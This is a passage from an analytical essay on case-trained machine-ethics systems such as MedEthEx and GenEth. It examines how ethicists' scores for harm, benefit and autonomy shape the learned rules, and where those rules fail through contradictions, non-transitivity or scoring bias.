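Moving the autonomy score from +2 to +1 changes the advice in seven of the nine combinations of harm and benefit. With the other scores fixed, moving harm up one level changes the advice in only two of 12 cases, and moving benefit up one level changes it in only one of 12. The advice is always the same whether the harm is "some" or "severe".

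The Andersons could fairly reply that the rule is working as intended. They think a doctor must respect a fully autonomous refusal and may challenge one that falls short, so the advice should depend on which kind of refusal it is. Even so, the scorer mostly settles whether to accept the refusal by judging how autonomous it is, before the rule is applied.

The question is hard to answer in the antibiotic case. The patient's beliefs are long-standing, which suggests his values won't change. But a sceptical scorer could ask whether his congregation is pressuring him, or whether fear of divine punishment counts as an irrational fear, and either doubt is enough for a score of +1.

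The size of the risk can also affect the answer. *Mental capacity, legal competence and consent to treatment* (Alec Buchanan, 2004) explains that patients need more mental capacity to count as legally competent when the stakes are higher. The usual justification is that doctors are balancing the patient's autonomy against their best interests. Allen Buchanan and Brock, whose intuitions helped settle the MedEthEx verdicts, defend a sliding scale of this kind.

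MedEthEx assumes the patient is competent, so a sliding scale for competence doesn't strictly apply. But a scorer who thinks in terms of such a scale could easily require more understanding from a patient who is about to die than from one who is about to lose a little comfort. The danger would then count twice, once as harm and again as a lower score for autonomy. Under the first clause, no amount of harm can override a fully autonomous refusal, but in practice severe harm could still lead to an override by making the scorer less willing to call the refusal fully autonomous.

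The published scores also assume that trying again will probably prevent severe harm, because that is the definition of the +2 it receives. But a man whose religion has long forbidden medicine may well still refuse treatment after another conversation. If the scorer thinks so, both actions should score 0 on harm and on benefit, and the case belongs in the top row, where the rule favours accepting his decision, whatever the autonomy score.

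### The months that count twice

The cancer patient in Case 3 stands to lose a few months of life. Anderson and colleagues count this as some harm, because he will die sooner, and also as a lost benefit, because he misses a somewhat longer life, so they seem to count the same months twice.

If the scorer had entered them only as a lost benefit, trying again would score (0, 1, -1) and accepting would score (0, -1, 1). These are the same scores as in Case 2, where the right action is to accept. The two cases have opposite verdicts, and only the extra entry under harm distinguishes their scores, so without it no rule of this form could cover both.

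The ethicist could have separated them differently by treating the extra months as a great benefit, which seems fair for a dying man. Case 3 would then have the same scores as Case 4, and the verdicts would agree. But Case 3 is the only training case in which avoiding harm supports the right action, so without it no case would support the third clause.

Anderson and colleagues note that the rule lets any harm justify a challenge, but a loss of benefit only if it is *severe*, and they take this as support for Ross's view that nonmaleficence carries more weight than beneficence. The support is rather weak, because it rests on how one ethicist scored one patient's last months and on the assumption that "some harm" and "some benefit" are about equally large. They don't look equal in these cases, since "some harm" means dying months early, while "some benefit" in Case 2 means relief from the symptoms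 of a passing virus.

### What subtraction takes for granted

Names such as "some harm" and "severe harm" rank outcomes, but subtracting the scores also assumes that the steps between them are equal. The step from severe harm (-2) to some harm (-1) counts as much as the step from some harm to none (0). Hardly anyone would agree with that if severe harm meant death and some harm meant a rash.

Subtraction also makes a choice between two violations look the same as a choice between two satisfactions:

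$$(-1) - (-2) = (+2) - (+1) = 1$$

In the case on the left, both actions harm the patient, one less severely than the other, and a doctor might think a third option is needed. Both actions on the right prevent harm, though one prevents more, so the doctor might see a choice between two good options.

Learning only from the differences between scores loses nothing in MedEthEx's own dilemma. The scores for harm and benefit come in equal and opposite pairs, so a difference of 2 can only mean +1 against -1, and a difference of 4 can only mean +2 against -2. The autonomy differences of 2 and 3 also each match only one pair of scores. If the designers relabelled severe harm as -5, the learner would find new bounds that produce the same advice. But when a system's cases include several pairs of scores with the same difference, the difference no longer identifies the scores behind it. This happens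 in GenEth's driving example with the bale of hay, where Anderson and Anderson score the collision as -1 if the car takes control and -2 if it doesn't, a choice between two violations.

Anderson and colleagues also give no formula for combining intensity, duration and the number of people affected into a single score. Their earlier utilitarian program, Jeremy, showed its calculations, so anyone who disliked the result could check the estimate for each person. In MedEthEx, the scorer combines these factors mentally. A year of mild pain and an hour of agony might both be scored -1, and a reviewer couldn't tell from the score which it was.

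The definitions also require that an action will "likely" cause or prevent harm. A patient whose refusal of a drug creates a one-in-five risk of death isn't likely to die, so on a literal reading the score for harm is 0. Most scorers would presumably enter something worse, but they would then be using their own scale instead of the defined one.

Since the MedEthEx definitions mention only the patient, the number of people affected is always one. In a domain where actions affect more people, the scorer would have to decide whether small benefits to many people add up to a large benefit. The Andersons rejected utilitarianism partly because it lets that kind of addition override an individual's rights.

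### Ten thousand shareholders

Hooker and Kim believe the Andersons' approach can't protect an individual from being harmed for the benefit of many. They imagine a manager unjustly accused of fraud. Her company could send her to prison by testifying falsely, which would satisfy the media and raise the share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point of benefit, they argue, the system can avoid endorsing the plan only by scoring the violation of her autonomy at -10,001. With a single shareholder, -2 would be enough. They see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people would profit from violating it.

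This gets the arithmetic wrong. The learned rule never adds scores across duties, and the first MedEthEx clause sets no limit on benefit. On Hooker and Kim's own scale, respecting autonomy scores +2 and violating it scores -2, so leaving the manager alone scores 4 points higher on autonomy than framing her. That satisfies the first clause however much the shareholders gain. Framing her satisfies no clause, because none allows an action to score 4 points lower on autonomy.

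Their underlying complaint still holds, though, because the answer depends on that +2. Suppose a scorer thinks leaving an innocent woman alone deserves only a 0. The difference on autonomy falls to 2, and the first clause no longer applies. Suppose the scorer also treats her imprisonment as severe harm, and scores the gain to the shareholders as +2 for framing her and -2 for leaving her alone. Framing her is now ahead by 4 on benefit and behind by 2 on autonomy, which meets the fourth clause. Leaving her alone meets the third. Each action counts as preferable to the other, so perjury and honesty are equally good under the rule.

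With only one shareholder, the scorer would probably call the benefit small. The difference on benefit would then be 2, the fourth clause would fail, and the system would prefer outright to leave her alone. So the number of people who profit can still affect whether the system protects her, through the benefit score rather than the autonomy score. MedEthEx was not meant for company fraud, and this example stretches its definitions a long way. But it shows that thresholds can stop accumulated benefits from outweighing a right only if the scorer gives the right a high enough number.

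The learning method does not determine what that number should be, and experts can disagree about it even in the Andersons' own domain. In the medication-reminder cases, the ethicist scored notifying an overseer as a violation of the patient's autonomy, but Hooker and Kim deny that it is one. They checked Buchanan and Brock's book and found no justification for the judgement beyond the authors' expert opinion. On their account, an action violates autonomy when it interferes with what someone has decided to *do*, and a patient's preference that the overseer not know is not a plan of action.

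If they are right, both actions should score 0 on autonomy. For a patient who refuses a medicine that would make him a little more comfortable, the differences would then be (0, 2, 0) for notifying and (0, -2, 0) for not notifying. Both meet the second MedEthEx clause, so a clear verdict against notifying becomes a tie.

Hooker and Kim would replace intuition with principles derived from the consistency of an agent's reasons, leaving people to judge only matters of fact. They probably don't succeed. They explicitly leave the concept of interference unanalysed. They also accept that a patient's informed consent removes the violation, provided the patient understands the consequences and has realistic alternatives. These conditions closely resemble the first two MedEthEx criteria, and someone still has to judge whether a particular patient meets them.

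Their evidence against expert intuition is also indirect. They cite a review to show that professional ethicists' intuitions are much like everyone else's, but acknowledge in a footnote that the review covers how well ethicists' behaviour matches their beliefs rather than their intuitions.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

A scorer can report the facts first and leave the evaluation to the rule only if the two can be separated. Some philosophers doubt that this is possible for many moral words. Bernard Williams called such words, or the concepts behind them, *thick*. His examples, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon quotes, include coward, lie, brutality and gratitude. Applying a thick concept is "world-guided", because people can get it right or wrong and can agree about a new case. It is also "action-guiding", because when the concept applies, it often gives someone a reason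 to act. "Right" and "ought" are thin, since they evaluate an action but describe very little of it.

"Fully autonomous" seems to be a thick term, since it describes the patient's understanding and circumstances and also implies that the doctor should not interfere with the patient's decision. If so, a scorer who enters +2 has already made part of the evaluation that the rule was supposed to make.

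A designer might hope to avoid this by writing a neutral description that picks out the same decisions. John McDowell, a South African philosopher, argued that this can't generally work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* lays out his argument roughly as follows:

1. If an evaluative concept could be split into a neutral description that covers exactly the same things and a separate evaluation, a person could learn to apply it to new cases from the description alone, without understanding its evaluative point.
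2. Nobody can learn to apply it that way.
3. So the concept can't be split like that.

The second step depends on imagining an outsider who can't enter, even in imagination, into the sexual morality behind the word "lewd". This outsider would probably struggle to predict what else its users will call lewd. The training cases raise a similar problem. One patient refuses antibiotics because of religious beliefs, and another refuses medicine because of rumours. Anderson and colleagues score the first decision as fully autonomous and the second as less so, because it rests on false information. An outsider who thought the religious beliefs were also false might see no difference. Seeing one is easier for someone who already thinks that a person's religion deserves a kind of respect that a rumour doesn't.

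Not everyone accepts McDowell's argument. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* explains that Charles Stevenson and Richard Hare thought a thick word can be separated into two parts. Someone who applies the word to a thing attributes certain purely descriptive qualities to it, and approves or disapproves of it because of them. If they were right, a designer could give the scorer a list of the qualities and leave out the approval or disapproval. The two patients might then differ only in that one has a long-standing belief about how to live and the other has a recent one about a drug.

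Others defend the separation without claiming that anyone can write such a list. Stephan Burton proposed that a thick term means something like "bad in virtue of some particular instance of" a descriptive quality, where the context determines which instances count. This may work as a defense of the theory, but it's little help to a designer, who needs the list. On another view, the evaluation comes from how people typically use a thick word, not from its meaning. A scorer could then, with some discipline, use the word without evaluating anything.

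Whichever side of this debate is right, MedEthEx's written definitions, which are an attempt at the designer's list, still contain "severe", "sufficient" and "irrational", and a scorer can't apply these words without deciding what matters. Some features should be easier to score. According to the encyclopedia, "painful" is plausibly a descriptive term, so two scorers with different moral views might well agree about how much a treatment hurts. They are much less likely to agree on whether a dying man's faith constrains his choice.

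### Measuring the four principles

Psychologists can also put numbers on these principles by asking people how important each one is. Page (2012), in *The four principles*, tried this with 94 first-year psychology students at the University of Queensland. She used Beauchamp and Childress's four principles and added confidentiality and truth-telling, which Beauchamp and Childress treat as parts of autonomy.

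The students first read four medical scenarios and rated, on seven-point scales, how ethical the action in each one was and whether they would do the same. They then compared the six principles two at a time, 15 pairs in all, and rated how strongly they preferred one to the other on a scale from 1 to 9. A technique called the Analytic Hierarchy Process converted each student's comparisons into a weight for each principle, with the six weights adding up to 1.

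| Principle | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nonmaleficence | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Justice | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Autonomy | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Confidentiality | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Beneficence | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Truth-telling | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Avoiding harm ranked clearly highest overall, but individuals differed a great deal. One student gave avoiding harm 0.48 and autonomy 0.07, while another gave avoiding harm 0.07 and confidentiality 0.47.

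The students weren't very consistent either. The technique produces a consistency ratio, where 0 means perfectly consistent and 1 means random. Its inventor recommends a ratio of no more than 0.10, but the students averaged 0.32. Removing the most inconsistent students didn't change the order or size of the average weights, so the group's preference for avoiding harm seems real, even if many of the individual weights are unreliable.

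The weights also did not predict what the students thought about actual cases. None of the 24 correlations between the six weights and the judgements on the four scenarios was statistically significant, and the largest, -0.17, would account for about 3% of the variation. One scenario, about a blood transfusion for a child whose parents were Jehovah's Witnesses, was fairly close to the antibiotic case, and judgements on it had a correlation of -0.01 with the weight on autonomy. With only 94 students, the study could have missed a weak relationship, and Page notes that the weights varied too little to predict much. She thinks the most likely explanation is that nobody yet has a model of how people use the principles to make decisions.

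Page's results partly support the approach taken in MedEthEx. The Andersons learned its rule from verdicts on particular cases, without asking anyone how much autonomy matters in general, and Page's results suggest that such abstract weights would have been a poor substitute for the verdicts.

But her study measured how much people care about a principle, whereas a MedEthEx score records how far an action satisfies it. Two students could give autonomy the same weight and still disagree about the transfusion, because one thinks parents who refuse treatment for their child are exercising autonomy and the other thinks the relevant autonomy is the child's.

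## What the learning step can and cannot correct

MedEthEx had no way to detect faults in its duties and scales. GenEth can at least prompt the ethicist when a new verdict contradicts an old one. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) explain that they leave the particular features, degrees and duties open in order to minimize bias. If the prompts caught most bad features and scores, the choices made before learning would matter much less.

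The Andersons use the same point to answer a standard criticism of attribute lists, that every case and rule has to fit a fixed set of attributes. They reply that the set isn't fixed in GenEth, because features and their ranges expand and contract to suit the current cases.

### The medication session

The demonstration in Anderson and Anderson's 2013 paper shows the method at its best. The ethicist enters a case in which a patient refuses a medicine and will be harmed without it, and the right action is to notify the overseer. The ethicist names harm as the relevant feature, and GenEth infers a duty to minimize it, with scores from -1 to +1. No case so far favours not notifying the overseer, so the program prompts the ethicist for one.

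The second case adds benefit as a feature. The medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the right action is not to notify. GenEth first proposes a duty to *minimize* benefit, because the right action lacks it. That duty would have fitted both cases, and only the ethicist's refusal to confirm it keeps it out, though the third case would have exposed the mistake. With a duty to maximize benefit instead, the right action scores worse on the only duty involved. A wider scale can't fix that, so GenEth requests another feature. The ethicist adds respect for autonomy and then scores the first case on it too.

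Benefit doesn't yet appear in the learned rule, so the program prompts the ethicist for a case in which benefit favours the right action. The ethicist describes a patient who refuses medicine that would eliminate debilitating symptoms, and judges that the device should report the refusal. On a scale from -1 to +1, this case has the same numbers as the previous one but the opposite verdict. GenEth reports a contradiction, and the ethicist widens the scale for benefit to run from -2 to +2.

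The session has now produced the same three duties that MedEthEx used. Anderson and Anderson report that the new rule gives equivalent answers for this dilemma, and they count this as a first validation of GenEth. The validation is limited because the aim was to rediscover a known rule, and whoever entered the cases presumably knew which duties MedEthEx had used. An ethicist starting from scratch might have produced a different list.

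The fourth case, the patient who doesn't respond to the reminder, goes beyond MedEthEx. Its scores on the three duties match those of the patient who refused a little comfort, but this time the device should notify, so the program reports another contradiction. The ethicist resolves it by adding interaction.

For each duty, the table gives the right action's score minus the wrong action's score. Interaction is assumed to be 0 in the first three cases, where the patient is answering.

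| Case | Right action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Harm without the medicine, patient refuses | Notify | 2 | 0 | -2 | 0 |
| B. A little comfort, patient refuses | Don't notify | 0 | -2 | 2 | 0 |
| C. Debilitating symptoms would vanish, patient refuses | Notify | 0 | 4 | -2 | 0 |
| D. Small benefit, patient doesn't respond | Notify | 0 | 2 | -2 | 2 |

The final rule prefers an action that meets any one of these clauses:

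1. $\Delta\text{harm} \ge 1$
2. $\Delta\text{interaction} \ge 1$
3. $\Delta\text{benefit} \ge 3$
4. $\Delta\text{harm} \ge -1 \,\wedge\, \Delta\text{benefit} \ge -3 \,\wedge\, \Delta\text{autonomy} \ge -1 \,\wedge\, \Delta\text{interaction} \ge -1$

### When two verdicts can't fit one rule

The form of the rule determines which sets of verdicts it cannot fit. For any two training cases, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the right action's leads over the wrong one on duty $i$ in the first and second case. The rule must cover both cases and exclude their reversals, $-x$ and $-y$, which GenEth uses as negative examples.

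Suppose $x_i + y_i \le 0$ on every duty. Then $-y_i \ge x_i$, so the second case reversed scores at least as high as the first case on every duty. A clause sets only lower bounds, so any rule of this form that covers the first case also covers the second case reversed.

If no two cases are related in this way, a rule always exists. One can write a separate clause for each case and use that case's own differences as the bounds. Each clause then covers its own case, and it could cover a reversed case only if the two sets of differences added up to zero or less on every duty. Such a rule would be badly overfitted, but it would be complete and consistent. So for training cases $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(m)}$,

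$$\text{a rule exists} \iff \text{no } j,k \text{ (including } j=k\text{) satisfy } x^{(j)}_i + x^{(k)}_i \le 0 \text{ for every duty } i$$

When $j = k$, the condition requires the right action to score higher than the other action on at least one duty. GenEth checks this for every case, and Case B failed the check before the ethicist added autonomy. The contradictions that Anderson and Anderson describe are pairs of cases with the same degrees and opposite verdicts, so the sums are exactly zero.

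They don't discuss pairs with sums below zero, but no rule fits those either. Suppose an ethicist wanted the device to report a refusal when a small benefit was at stake, but not when a large one was. The differences in harm, benefit and autonomy would be (0, 2, -2) and (0, -4, 2), which add up to (0, -2, 0).

In the finished session, every pair passes. B and C add up to (0, 2, 0, 0), where the 2 is the extra benefit that the wider scale allowed. B and D add up to (0, 0, 0, 2), where the 2 comes from interaction. Without those two repairs, both sums would be all zeros.

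A prompt is therefore good evidence that something is wrong with the verdicts, the features or the scores, but the absence of a prompt is much weaker evidence that they are right, since each pair of cases needs only one duty with a positive sum to pass the check. Adding a feature can never create a clash and may remove one, so the check tends to get easier to pass as the list of features grows.

The check also doesn't test whether a feature is morally relevant. No ethicist would separate B and D by noting that the unresponsive patient lives on the third floor, but the arithmetic would allow it. If the ethicist scored this feature the way interaction was scored in the session, the sums would be identical, the contradiction would disappear, and the device would report every third-floor patient who missed a tablet.

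### Four answers to one prompt

GenEth allows three ways to remove a contradiction: changing a verdict, adding a feature or widening a feature's range. These repairs lead to different rules.

Cases B and C clashed because both patients refused a medicine that would benefit them, but only C's refusal was to be reported. The ethicist widened the scale. She could instead have kept the narrow scale and added a feature for relief from debilitating symptoms, which only C's medicine provides, or decided that one of the two verdicts was wrong.

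Suppose a violinist refuses a tablet that would steady her hands for a concert she has waited years to play. The tablet would benefit her considerably, but she has no debilitating symptoms. The table shows what the device would do for her, and for B and C, after each repair.

| Repair | B (a little comfort) | C (debilitating symptoms) | Violinist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the scale for benefit | Don't notify | Notify | Notify |
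| Add relief from debilitating symptoms | Don't notify | Notify | **Don't notify** |
| Change the verdict on C | Don't notify | Don't notify | Don't notify |
| Change the verdict on B | Notify | Notify | Notify |

These answers don't depend on how the program searches for its bounds. In each row, the violinist has the same numbers as a training case, and any complete and consistent rule has to decide the training cases correctly. After the first repair she matches C, and after the second she matches B.

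The repairs in the first two rows both preserve the ethicist's two verdicts, and the program accepts either one, but they lead to different verdicts about the violinist. The first makes any large enough benefit a reason to override a refusal, while the second does so only when the patient is suffering. A doctor could reasonably hold either view. The ethicist chose between them, perhaps without realising it, when she answered a question about how to represent two cases.

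The list of repairs also omits the possibility that one of the existing scores is wrong. In Case D, not notifying scores +1 on respect for autonomy, as though the silent patient had made a choice. But someone who doesn't answer hasn't refused anything, so both actions could score 0 on autonomy. D would then be (0, 2, 0) on the original three duties, and its sum with B would be (0, 0, 2), which would remove the contradiction without a fourth feature.

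An ethicist can make this correction by editing the case, but the prompt steers her towards adding a feature, which affects later decisions. Suppose a patient is asleep when his tablet is due, and the tablet is harmless but no longer helps him. The interaction clause in the published rule makes the device notify the overseer. With the corrected autonomy score and no interaction feature, all the differences would be 0, so nothing would favour notifying. The published rule may still be safer, since a patient who doesn't respond may have collapsed. But in that case the ethicist was concerned about possible harm, and the feature she added records only whether the patient responded.

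### The mildly speeding driver

An error can also pass without any prompt. From the six driving cases, Anderson and Anderson obtained a rule with five clauses, where "harm" stands for the prevention of imminent harm to persons:

1. $\Delta\text{lane} \ge 1$
2. $\Delta\text{collision} \ge 1$
3. $\Delta\text{harm} \ge 1$
4. $\Delta\text{speed} \ge 1 \,\wedge\, \Delta\text{harm} \ge -1$
5. $\Delta\text{lane} \ge -1 \,\wedge\, \Delta\text{autonomy} \ge -1 \,\wedge\, \Delta\text{speed} \ge -1 \,\wedge\, \Delta\text{harm} \ge -1$

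In this order, the fourth clause covers Case 5, the driver who speeds greatly for no apparent reason, and the fifth covers Case 1, the driver who changes lanes to avoid an object. The paper's text mistakenly swaps these two.

Anderson and Anderson later tested the rule on a new case, in which the driver is only mildly exceeding the speed limit. They don't publish the scores for this case. In the training cases, greatly exceeding the limit scores 2 and the hospital driver's speeding scores 1, with a positive sign for taking control and a negative sign for leaving the driver alone. A scorer could give mild speeding a 1 because the driver is breaking the limit, or a 0 because a couple of miles an hour is too little to count.

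If it scores 1, taking control is ahead by 2 on speed and behind by 2 on autonomy. Taking control meets the fourth clause and leaving the driver in control meets none, so the car takes over. If it scores 0, the two actions differ only on autonomy. Leaving the driver in control meets the fifth clause, so the car does nothing.

Even adding the case to the training set with a verdict might not expose a bad score.

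| Score | Ethicist's verdict | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take control | The current rule already fits |
| 1 | Leave the driver in control | The rule has to change, but there is no contradiction |
| 0 | Take control | **Contradiction prompt** |
| 0 | Leave the driver in control | The current rule already fits |

Only one of the four combinations produces a contradiction. An ethicist who wants the car to leave mild speeders alone can enter either score, and the learner will find a rule that gives her verdict. This helps her somewhat, because her verdict on the case can make up for a score she might later think too high. On the road, though, the car has only the score, with no verdict from her to make up for it.

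Here too, the learning method determines part of the rule. Case 5 is ahead by 4 on speed, so a bound of 1, 2, 3 or 4 in the fourth clause would fit all six training cases. GenEth uses 1, the lowest bound that excludes the negative examples. With a bound of 3, the car would no longer have a reason to take over from the mild speeder. The ethicists supplied no verdict that favours 1 over 3. In this clause, the seemingly technical preference for a rule that covers as many new cases as possible makes the car take over from more drivers.

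### A fault that anyone can read off the rule

Some mistakes are much easier to find. Under the first clause, an action is preferable if it is ahead by 1 on staying in lane. Under the third, it is preferable if it is ahead by 1 on preventing harm. Neither clause mentions the other's duty, so if a car must either stay in its lane and hit a person or swerve and miss him, each action counts as preferable to the other. The same fault produced the tie in Arvan's pile-up, but a careful reader could find it in the text of the rule, without such an elaborate case or any scores.

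A program could also find this conflict, because two clauses can favour opposite actions whenever their bounds add up to zero or less on every duty, counting an unwritten bound as the lowest possible value. This is the earlier condition applied to clauses instead of cases. By this test, all ten pairs of clauses in the driving rule can conflict, although some of the conflicts require a difference of exactly 1.

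Ties alone might be tolerable. But Anderson and Anderson also call the preference relation transitive (if *a* is preferable to *b* and *b* to *c*, then *a* is preferable to *c*) and propose that machines use it to sort their possible actions. The published rule isn't transitive. Suppose there are three options, and they score the same on collision and speed:

| Option | Lane | Autonomy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
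| *a*. The car takes control, stays in lane and hits the person | 1 | -1 | -1 |
| *b*. The driver swerves and misses the person | -1 | 1 | 1 |
| *c*. The driver stays in lane and hits the person | 1 | 1 | -1 |

Option *a* is preferable to *b* by the first clause, and *b* is preferable to *c* by the third. But *a* is not preferable to *c*, because it scores 2 lower on autonomy and the same on everything else. The fifth clause makes *c* preferable to *a*, so the ranking is circular. This can't happen in the driving dilemma, which has only two actions, but it could happen in a robot that sorts a longer list.

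One more training case would fix this fault, just as it would for Arvan's pile-up. The mild speeder is harder to deal with because nothing is wrong with the fourth clause as written. Whether the clause gives a sensible answer depends on what a score of 1 for speeding means, and the rule doesn't define that.

### Reasons that change sides

Doing better on a duty never counts against an action, so every rule of this form is *monotone*. If one action is preferable to another, it remains preferable when its score on some duty rises and everything else stays the same.

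The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that reasons work like this. He is the best-known defender of moral particularism, the view that moral judgement doesn't depend on a supply of general principles. His main argument is that a feature can be a reason for an action in one situation and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. In one of his examples, I have borrowed a book from you, which would normally give me a reason to return it. Then I discover that you stole it from the library. Dancy thinks I now have no reason at all to give it back to you, rather than a reason that is outweighed by a better one to take it to the library.

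*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* associates particularism with learning from cases, and principle-based ethics with programming a theory in advance. GenEth doesn't fit this division because it learns from cases a principle in which each duty always counts in the same direction, which Dancy rejects.

To see how GenEth would handle a reason that counts against an action in some cases and for it in others, suppose it has to advise whether to fine a landlord who has cheated his tenants. Fining him causes some harm, so the fine scores -1 on the duty to minimize harm and letting him off scores +1. If the ethicist thinks the fine is right, it scores 2 lower than letting him off on the only duty in the system, and GenEth prompts the ethicist for another feature.

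Ross would probably have added justice. The harm would still count against the fine, and justice would outweigh it. Someone who agrees with Dancy might say that this harm doesn't count against the fine at all, since the landlord deserves it. She could split the feature in two. If $h$ is the amount of harm an action does, then

$$h_{\text{deserved}} = \begin{cases} h & \text{if the person deserves it} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad h_{\text{undeserved}} = h - h_{\text{deserved}}$$

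with a duty to maximize the first and minimize the second. Both duties are monotone, so the program can learn a rule that favours harming the landlord and opposes harming his tenants. The same method works for any feature that changes sides, as long as somebody can specify when it does. Dancy's argument therefore doesn't show that GenEth is unable to represent such cases.

But the scorer now has to decide who deserves to be harmed and how much, which is a large part of the moral question. Deserved harm can never count against an action, so if that duty has a clause of its own, a fine that bankrupts the landlord would be preferable to a modest one. The only way to prevent this is to define the excess harm as undeserved. The scorer then has to work out which part of each fine is excessive, which is most of a judge's work, and the learned rule only has to compare two numbers.

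The learner can't choose between the two analyses either, because the justice feature and the split feature both give the right action a positive difference on some duty and so pass the check.

### Whether the program could invent its own features

Every inductive logic programming system, whether or not it deals with ethics, builds its rules from *background knowledge*, a supplied set of facts and relations. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020), a standard introduction to the field, compares background knowledge to the features in other kinds of machine learning.

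They give the example of a learner that has to predict who is happy. Alice and Bob both build Lego for a living, but only Alice enjoys Lego, and only Alice is happy. The program learns that Lego builders who enjoy Lego are happy. If nobody had recorded what Alice and Bob enjoy, they would differ only in name, and no general rule could separate them. ILP systems also usually treat anything the background knowledge doesn't establish as false, so they can't distinguish a fact that nobody has recorded from one that somebody has checked and ruled out.

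The designer also sets a *language bias*, which restricts the rules the program may consider. It can specify which *predicates* (named properties or relations) a rule may use and how many conditions the rule may have. GenEth's bias requires every condition to be a lower bound on a duty difference. Cropper and Dumančić call choosing a suitable bias a major challenge, and another survey, *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2021), reports that over-reliance on hand-crafted background knowledge is a common criticism of ILP.

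The field's usual answer is *predicate invention*, in which the program creates new predicates. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example. A program is given only facts about who is whose mother or father, and has to learn what a grandparent is. Without invention, it needs four rules, one each for the mother's mother, mother's father, father's mother and father's father. If it invents a relation that covers both mothers and fathers, it needs only one rule for grandparents. The program isn't given the word "parent" for this relation, however, and an invented predicate with no meaningful name is hard to understand or reuse.

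Predicate invention of this kind wouldn't have found the interaction feature. The program defines each new predicate in terms of those it already has, so two cases with the same recorded facts will also have the same values for any predicate it invents. Before the ethicist added interaction, the patient who refused a little comfort and the patient who didn't respond had identical scores on harm, benefit and autonomy, so no combination of those scores could separate them. A program with access to the device's log might have detected that one patient answered and the other didn't, but somebody would still have had to decide to include the log.

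Large language models have recently made inventing predicates more practical. In *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model propose new predicates, then ran them on examples in Prolog, a logic programming language. The model received the results and could revise its proposals up to three times. The task was to learn nine types of poker hand from the suit and rank of each card. An ILP system alone learned none of the nine when it could take the cards in any order, and six when each card had a fixed position. Across seven language models, the average success rate was 58% with unchecked predicates, 73% when the models criticised their own proposals, and 80% when the predicates were checked in Prolog instead.

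The check in Prolog works a little like GenEth's contradiction prompt. When one model was learning what a pair is, its first rule required two cards of the same suit. Tests showed that hands without a pair often met this condition too, and the model switched to requiring two cards of the same rank.

But this experiment had two advantages that ethics lacks. Poker has official definitions, so Yu and colleagues could count a trial as a success only if the program found the correct rule. They could also disguise the cards as railway cars to stop the models from relying on poker information in their training text. Thoroughly disguising a moral case would remove the facts that make a consideration recognisable as moral. Without a disguise, a model may propose only the features that are common in its training text. Such proposals could still be useful, since a model might suggest that the contagious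 patient's family matters, but an ethicist would have to assess each one as another moral opinion.

Yang, Wu and Yue (2025) automated the language bias in *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*. One language-model agent wrote a list of predicates from sample descriptions, and another checked it for missing concepts, duplicates and irrelevant entries. A third agent translated the descriptions into facts, from which an ILP program learned the rules. The system was about 88% accurate at deciding which shoes suit a business occasion, but a method in which the language model refined its own rules reached 98% with one model. On a harder task about how coloured pieces touch, the ILP system reached 81%, compared with 73% for its best rival.

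In both tasks, the researchers wrote the true rules first and generated the descriptions from them, so the text always contained the facts that mattered. An account of a medical dilemma may leave out such facts, because whoever wrote it chose what to mention.

In *ALBI* (2026), a language model proposes the rules and Prolog tests them, but a person still declares which predicates the rules may use. *Satisfiability Modulo Theory Meets Inductive Logic Programming* (2025) describes tasks in which a program must both invent a relation and set a numerical threshold, such as how much influence a neighbour in a network needs to have. When the program couldn't invent relations, it could express the right rule only for the simplest task, and when invention was all it could do, it found the relation but set the thresholds badly. GenEth adjusts thresholds but leaves the inventing to the ethicist.

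According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), it is still unresolved how a machine can transform its own representational language and invent concepts that its designers didn't specify. Science at least has an independent way to test what a machine comes up with. King's robot Adam, for example, formed hypotheses about yeast genes and then ran experiments that could refute them. A new moral feature can only be tested by asking an ethicist about more cases, and if she never considers the violinist, wider benefit and relief from symptoms will look like equally good features.

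## Where the scores come from when the system is in use

Ethicists score the training cases, but they can't be present every time a doctor or robot uses the rule. Once the system is in use, someone or something else has to score each new situation, usually with no expert verdict to check the scores against.

### The health worker's questionnaire

MedEthEx gets its scores by asking the health worker questions. Anderson and colleagues gave each duty a finite-state automaton, which is a fixed set of paths where each answer determines what comes next. A path starts with a question about the dilemma and ends in either a score or a request for more information. Ethicists supplied the knowledge behind the paths, so they fixed in advance how the health worker's answers become scores. The team started with an adviser rather than a robot partly because a program can ask a person for information that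 a machine would struggle to collect on its own.

The questionnaire has advantages over asking a doctor for a number from -2 to +2. Two doctors who give the same answers get the same scores, and a reviewer with a record of the answers could find the one that produced a disputed score. When a doctor doesn't know something, the questionnaire can also lead to a request for more information instead of a guess.

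But the paths can favour one result without anyone intending it. Suppose the path for autonomy asks one question for each of the three criteria for a fully autonomous decision. Three yeses give +2 and any no gives +1. Now suppose a doctor answers each question wrongly 10% of the time, and that the errors are independent. A patient who meets all three criteria gets the wrong score with probability

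$$1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$$

A patient who fails exactly one criterion wrongly gets +2 only if the doctor misses that failure and answers the other two questions correctly, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081. A doctor with this error rate is therefore more than three times as likely to downgrade a fully autonomous decision as to upgrade a decision with one defect. Because a score of +1 usually leads MedEthEx to recommend another attempt at persuasion, most of these errors would expose patients to further persuasion when they should have been left alone.

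### Hours, batteries and refused tablets

EthEl, the medication reminder, had to calculate its scores without anyone supplying them at the time. In the Andersons' 2008 design, a doctor entered the time of each dose, the most harm that missing it could do, and the number of hours before that harm would occur. The doctor also entered the most good the medicine could do and how long that benefit would take to be lost. The program used these figures to change the scores over time.

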